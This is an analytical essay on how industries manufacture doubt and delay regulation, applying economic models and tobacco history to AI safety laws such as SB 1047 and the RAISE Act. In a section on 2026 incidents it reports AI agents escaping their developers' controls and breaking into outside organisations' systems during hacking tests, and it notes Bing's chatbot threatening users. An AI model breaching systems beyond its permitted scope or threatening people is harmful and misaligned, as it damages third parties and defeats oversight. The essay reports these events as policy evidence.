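*Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018) presents a mathematical model of an industry whose pollution may be harmful. Scientists run experiments to estimate the probability of harm. The industry can buy reports concluding that the pollution is harmless, each at a fixed cost. Citizens do not know who paid for these reports and give them the same weight as independent research. The government then sets the pollution limit that citizens would think best, so the industry gains by reassuring them.

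An earlier version of the paper, Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, includes a worked example. Each experiment gives the right answer 64.7% of the time. A finding of no harm is therefore 0.647 / 0.353 = 1.83 times as likely if the pollution is harmless as if it is harmful. Citizens update correctly, except that they count the industry's reports as real experiments. After m reports,

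citizens' odds of harm = scientists' odds of harm / 1.83^m

If scientists are 90% sure of harm, their odds are 9 to 1. Five reports cut the citizens' odds to 0.43 to 1, a probability of about 30%. The table applies the example's figures to several levels of scientific belief. The model allows fractions of a report.

| Scientists' belief in harm | Reports the industry buys | Citizens' belief in harm |
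|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 30% |
| 90% | 5.0 | 30% |
| 96% | 6.6 | 30% |
| 98% | 0 | 98% |

When scientists' belief is at 20%, citizens want only mild regulation, and a report would cost the industry more than it saved. When scientists' belief is above 30%, the industry buys just enough reports to keep public belief at 30%, which takes more reports as scientists become surer. At about 97%, the cost of the reports equals the extra profit from lenient regulation, so the industry stops buying them and public belief jumps to match the scientists'.

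The effect on policy is large until then. The industry in the example would emit 10 units of pollution without regulation. Citizens who put the risk at 30% want a limit of 7.4 units, but a government that accepted the scientists' estimate of 90% would set the limit at 3.8 units.

Tobacco companies behaved somewhat like this. They denied the harm from active smoking in the 1950s and 1960s, then the harm from secondhand smoke, on which the research was newer, from the 1970s to the 1990s. Their opposition to regulation continued after doubt stopped working. They could still sue, call a referendum or ask a state to override its cities, and a court can rule that the FDA exceeded its authority without doubting that smoking causes cancer. Bramoullé and Orset did not include lobbying in their model, but they suspect that a sudden drop in spending on doubt would come with a sharp rise in lobbying.

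The model cannot be used to estimate how many months an industry can delay regulation, because its time periods do not correspond to months or years. It also leaves out any rival group campaigning for regulation. Bramoullé and Orset expect that such a group would make the industry spend more on creating doubt, but could also make it give up sooner.

They also studied who should decide how much research to fund. A government that wants to please citizens may choose an amount that leaves enough uncertainty for the industry to reassure them. In the example, if scientists start out 90% sure of harm, this government achieves only about 10% of the best possible social welfare, compared with 53% under an independent agency, which funds so much research that little uncertainty remains for the industry to exploit.

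An industry may not have to produce misleading results to influence policymakers. In another model, from *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), a propagandist influences them by changing which evidence reaches them. Some honest studies point the wrong way by chance, and the propagandist can promote those. Journalists who report both sides to be fair can also slow policymakers down.

Industry can also create doubt about its opponents. In a model from the Paris School of Economics, an industry spreads unverifiable claims that make a campaigning group look extreme, so politicians discount the group's advice and do not legislate. In a variation, the industry sets up a think tank whose bias it deliberately keeps unclear.

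### When opponents can simply ask for proof

In Bramoullé and Orset's example, the industry spends nothing on creating doubt as long as scientists put the risk below 30%. When California debated SB 1047, many officials probably considered a catastrophe caused by AI less likely than that. Opponents could truthfully say that nobody had observed one, without spending money or setting up a research committee.

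Several opponents of California's SB 1047 asked for more evidence of AI's risks, including Representative Zoe Lofgren in her letter to Newsom. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote after the veto that lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understood AI's "marginal risks", the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. They also quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser who said there had been no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. People therefore ask for more proof even of discrimination, which is better documented than catastrophic harm.

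Paid opponents of AI rules have focused on costs, such as lost start-ups, a patchwork of state laws and CCIA's $600 billion estimate. This is roughly what the model predicts, as is Tran and colleagues' finding that companies cite less research than other commenters on AI policy. However, companies may simply leave citing research to others.

The research that commenters did cite was almost evenly split between peer-reviewed articles and preprints, which are papers that other experts have not yet formally checked. Preprints make it easier for an official to say that the science is unsettled, though they can be sound, and AI researchers rely on them heavily because the field moves quickly. Politics may also keep a new study from persuading the people who were waiting for it. Tran and colleagues describe a study of the research cited by congressional committees and think tanks, which found that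 only 5% of the papers were cited by both Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned bodies.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Five days before Newsom's veto, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence of risk, and warned that a major law could do more harm than good if lawmakers did not understand the risk. This concern is reasonable, since a rule that targets the wrong models may burden developers without protecting anyone.

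They recommended more transparency, incident reporting, research on marginal risk and possibly a registry of capable models. They also wanted experts to agree in advance on which policy responses should follow from specific conditions, such as a model gaining a particular capability.

The proposal did not specify how much evidence would be enough or set a date for the blueprint. Casper and colleagues found its four milestones too vague to tell when anyone had met them. One milestone is a taxonomy of AI risks, but there was already a public database of risks that could count as one. A company that wanted delay could quote the proposal's demand for a high standard and leave out its recommendations on transparency.

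Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is biased. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Researchers can measure a chatbot's insults more easily than its effects on society. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches.

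Their most useful contribution is the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning the release of a dangerous model. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to document tests or report incidents. Limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone reporting requirements, because the reports would supply the missing evidence.

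California and New York both made two concessions, dropping a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk and a requirement for outside audits. The demand for better evidence is a reason to drop the ban, but lawmakers who wanted such evidence should have kept the audits. An audit would show whether a developer follows its own safety plan, which officials cannot easily learn in any other way. Cost or a shortage of auditors might still justify dropping the audits.

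Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce more evidence, including registration, risk assessments and whistleblower protections. By their count, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part by February 2025. The United States had adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

They answer two objections to these measures. The first is that the measures would burden developers, but they think the burden is small because the largest companies had already promised to do much of the work. The second is that information from process rules could lead to stricter laws or to lawsuits. They reply that a democracy should not need protection from its own access to information. That is a good answer for the public, but it will not reassure a company. They quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's written note about a possible fault could help a plaintiff in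 court. A developer may therefore have a financial reason to keep the evidence thin, which would reduce its legal risk and also delay any rule that requires evidence first.

The comparison with tobacco is less convincing. It pairs Lofgren's letter with the testimony of a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The wording is similar, but the doctor's demand was less reasonable because that evidence already existed. The Surgeon General had by then reported that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas nobody could have given Lofgren a comparable body of studies on mass casualties from AI.

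The researchers who made the 2024 call do not seem to have wanted delay for its own sake. Five of them later worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), the report of Newsom's expert group, and Rishi Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. The report supported transparency and outside evaluation, so by June 2025 the two sides largely agreed about process rules. Their remaining disagreement was about how long to wait before restricting what developers may do.

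An essay in Transformer responded to the 2024 call with a way to shorten that wait. Because nobody wants to see a catastrophe before acting to prevent one, it proposes that lawmakers require "if-then" commitments, under which a company must apply certain safeguards if its model gains a certain dangerous capability. Until then, the company would only have to write a plan and test its models. The essay warns that if lawmakers start work only after a model gains such a capability, legislation might take another 24 months. California's experience suggests that this is realistic, since almost 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect.

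*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for shifting the burden of proof to developers, because they hold much of the information about their products and should understand the threat those products pose before selling them. It cites a judge's dissent that applied the same reasoning to nuclear tests. The argument works well for tests that a developer can run, but less well for a demand to prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe, since no amount of testing could establish that.

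Waiting and acting early can both be mistakes. Bramoullé and Orset cite a European Environment Agency review that found far fewer cases of needless precaution than of early warnings that governments ignored and later research confirmed. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to those who prefer to wait, because the victims of a harmful product are easier to count than the benefits lost when a needless rule keeps a product off the market.

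### What the agent incidents of 2026 changed

The evidence on frontier AI grew in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

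These incidents made it harder to call the risks hypothetical, because they showed that agents could escape their developers' controls and attack real targets. But they did not show that a model could kill thousands of people, or that publishing a safety plan would have prevented the attacks, so a sceptic could accept the evidence and still ask for more before supporting a particular rule.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in September it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. This change resembles the abrupt reversals in Bramoullé and Orset's model, but OpenAI could also have wanted a national rule to replace stricter state laws. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president had helped to fund, later spent millions of dollars on the general election.

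The effect on public opinion is harder to detect. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the voters' backlash mainly to AI data centres. People can object to a data centre's electricity use without having heard of an attack by AI agents. Surveying voters with the same questions in June and August would provide better evidence than the election.

The incidents had led to little binding law in the United States by early December. Illinois had passed its audit requirement before they happened. The White House accord followed about two months later, but its promises are voluntary. The White House had also begun to change its view of AI's risks in April, before the incidents. The incidents may yet make it easier to pass a law in 2027, when many state legislatures meet again.

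### Why small groups organise more easily

The number of parties a rule affects influences both how much opposition it attracts and how credible that opposition is. The economist Mancur Olson explained part of this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A campaign against a rule benefits every company the rule would have covered, including those that paid nothing towards the campaign, so each company would prefer the others to pay.

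This problem is easy to solve in a small group. Suppose a rule would cost companies $60 million in total, and a $3 million campaign would certainly stop it. If the rule's cost is split equally among six developers, each stands to lose $10 million, so any of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If it is split equally among 6,000 businesses, each stands to lose $10,000, so none would pay $3 million alone, even though the campaign would save the group 20 times what it cost.

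Large groups can still organise if they offer their members benefits other than lobbying. A business may join a chamber of commerce for its training, contacts or legal advice, and the chamber can spend some of the membership fees on lobbying. Colorado's businesses already belonged to such associations when the legislature passed the AI Act. Many hospitals and universities also had their own lobbyists, which helps explain why so many organisations could respond.

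In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics by who gains from a rule as well as who bears its burden.

| | A few parties pay | Many parties pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A few parties gain** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides bargain | Client politics: those who gain lobby hard, and those who pay may hardly notice |
| **Many parties gain** | Entrepreneurial politics: those who pay resist, and somebody has to champion the rest | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise |

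SB 1047 and the RAISE Act are examples of entrepreneurial politics. A few developers would have borne the costs, while any reduction in the risk of catastrophe would have benefited almost everyone a little. Bills like these depend heavily on a committed sponsor, such as Scott Wiener or Alex Bores, so opponents have a reason to campaign against the sponsor, as Leading the Future did against Bores in New York.

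Preemption looks more like client politics, because developers would gain a great deal from it while each resident of a state would lose a little protection. Yet the Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The scheme fits this vote better if the losers also include state officials, because legislators and attorneys general would have lost some of their own power and were already well organised.

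Colorado's Act does not fit neatly into any of the four categories. It spread its costs over thousands of businesses, which should have made organising difficult, but the cost to each was large enough that many objected.

A small group of companies can organise more easily, but it has less credibility because legislators expect regulated companies to object and pay more attention to outsiders. When a law imposes costs on thousands of businesses, legislators hear from hospitals and employers whom nobody had to recruit. Manufactured opposition should therefore be more valuable against frontier AI rules, which affect few companies, than against laws like Colorado's. Bertrand and colleagues' finding about concentrated industries supports this.

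Frontier AI rules might slightly benefit hundreds of millions of people, but hardly any of them will pay to campaign for the rules. The groups that speak for them therefore tend to depend on a few large donors, such as Dustin Moskovitz or Anthropic. Olson's reasoning explains why both sides rely so much on a few funders.

### Ball's warning about a central regulator

A rule that regulates few companies can still attract many lobbyists if it creates an agency with broad powers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, uses this argument against a central AI regulator. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies, among others. Ball expects these groups to lobby such a regulator for rules that slow AI down or make it less useful. They might, for example, ask it to require licensed professionals to review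 any AI output that competes with their work.

These trades would usually ask for stricter rules and mostly spend their own money, but they could still delay a safety rule. If a law on model testing also had to settle whether AI may give legal advice, lawmakers would have to resolve disputes with lawyers as well as developers. The law would then face many more objectors, few of whom had any interest in safety testing.

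Ball's concern applies mainly to a regulator with a general mandate. New York's new office will collect safety plans and incident reports from a few large developers. The office cannot license professions, so a lawyers' association has little to gain by lobbying it. Ball concedes that interest groups will try to influence AI policy under any system. A narrow mandate therefore seems a good way to limit the problem.

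Ball proposes instead that the government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers who chose to join would receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This might reduce lobbying by other trades, but it creates a new risk of industry influence, because certifiers competing for developers' business have a reason to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but their effect would depend largely on how firmly the government enforced them.

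### How the two factors combine

The formula for the expected time to pass a rule shows why evidence and numbers are best considered together. With four venues, six months a round and five objectors, each with a 10% chance of forcing another round, a rule takes 40.6 months. If stronger evidence cuts that chance to 2%, the expected time falls to

4 × 6 / (1 − 0.02)^5 = 26.6 months

That is almost the same as the time with a single objector at 10%, so better evidence can save about as much time as removing most of the opposition.

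Stronger evidence also shortens the delay a funder can buy. Two paid objectors among the five add 7.7 months when the chance is 10%, but only about one month when it is 2%.

A large number of objectors matters most when the evidence is thin. With 20 independent objectors, the expected time is 36 months at a 2% chance and 197 months at a 10% chance. In practice, legislators would drop the bill or trade away clauses long before 16 years had passed, but the second figure shows why a law that affects many businesses may need stronger evidence to pass on time.

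The tobacco cases show that the effect of evidence also depends on the type of objection, which this calculation leaves out. Evidence about health lowers the chance that an objection about health will succeed, but it has little effect on an objection about trade law or an agency's powers. The same may be true of AI. Better evidence of catastrophic risk would weaken the argument that the risk is hypothetical, but a developer could still argue that Congress, rather than a state, should deal with it.

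### Why the comparison remains weak

Only five AI rules in the table have a start date that can be compared with an earlier one. Two of them belong to the same EU law, and New York copied much of its text from California, so the five are not all independent. With so few cases, a different decision by one governor could reverse the pattern.

The strength of the evidence and the number of regulated parties also vary together. The frontier AI rules had thin evidence and few regulated parties, while Colorado's rules and the EU's rules for high-risk systems had better evidence and many regulated parties. If weak evidence lengthens a delay and a small number of parties shortens it, the two effects could partly cancel out, which might be why California's delay was only a month longer than Colorado's. The comparison would be more useful if it included an AI rule with strong evidence and either thousands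 of regulated parties or only a few.

The EU's ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent comes close to the second kind, since the harm was obvious and probably few respectable companies wanted to defend such systems. The ban took effect quickly, but it is weak evidence of how long a more contested rule would take.

Related research suggests that both factors matter. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged the use of AI. In one, British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that graded their exams. The organisations being challenged often denied or played down the harm, or delayed by making limited concessions. Challengers' results depended partly on how tangible the harm was and on whether they could form a coalition, and these factors affected one another. The study selected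 well-documented cases, which probably favours disputes that drew a lot of attention. It also covered complaints about AI systems rather than the passage of laws, so its cases cannot be added to the table.

The EU's duties on general-purpose models fit the account worst. The evidence of systemic risk was thin and well-funded companies asked for a two-year pause, yet the duties started on the planned day. The formula would have predicted some delay, but it does not account for a start date already written into law. California and New York had no start date in law when their governors considered the bills. Colorado did, but its legislature moved the date twice, and the opponents there included thousands of businesses that faced their own costs.
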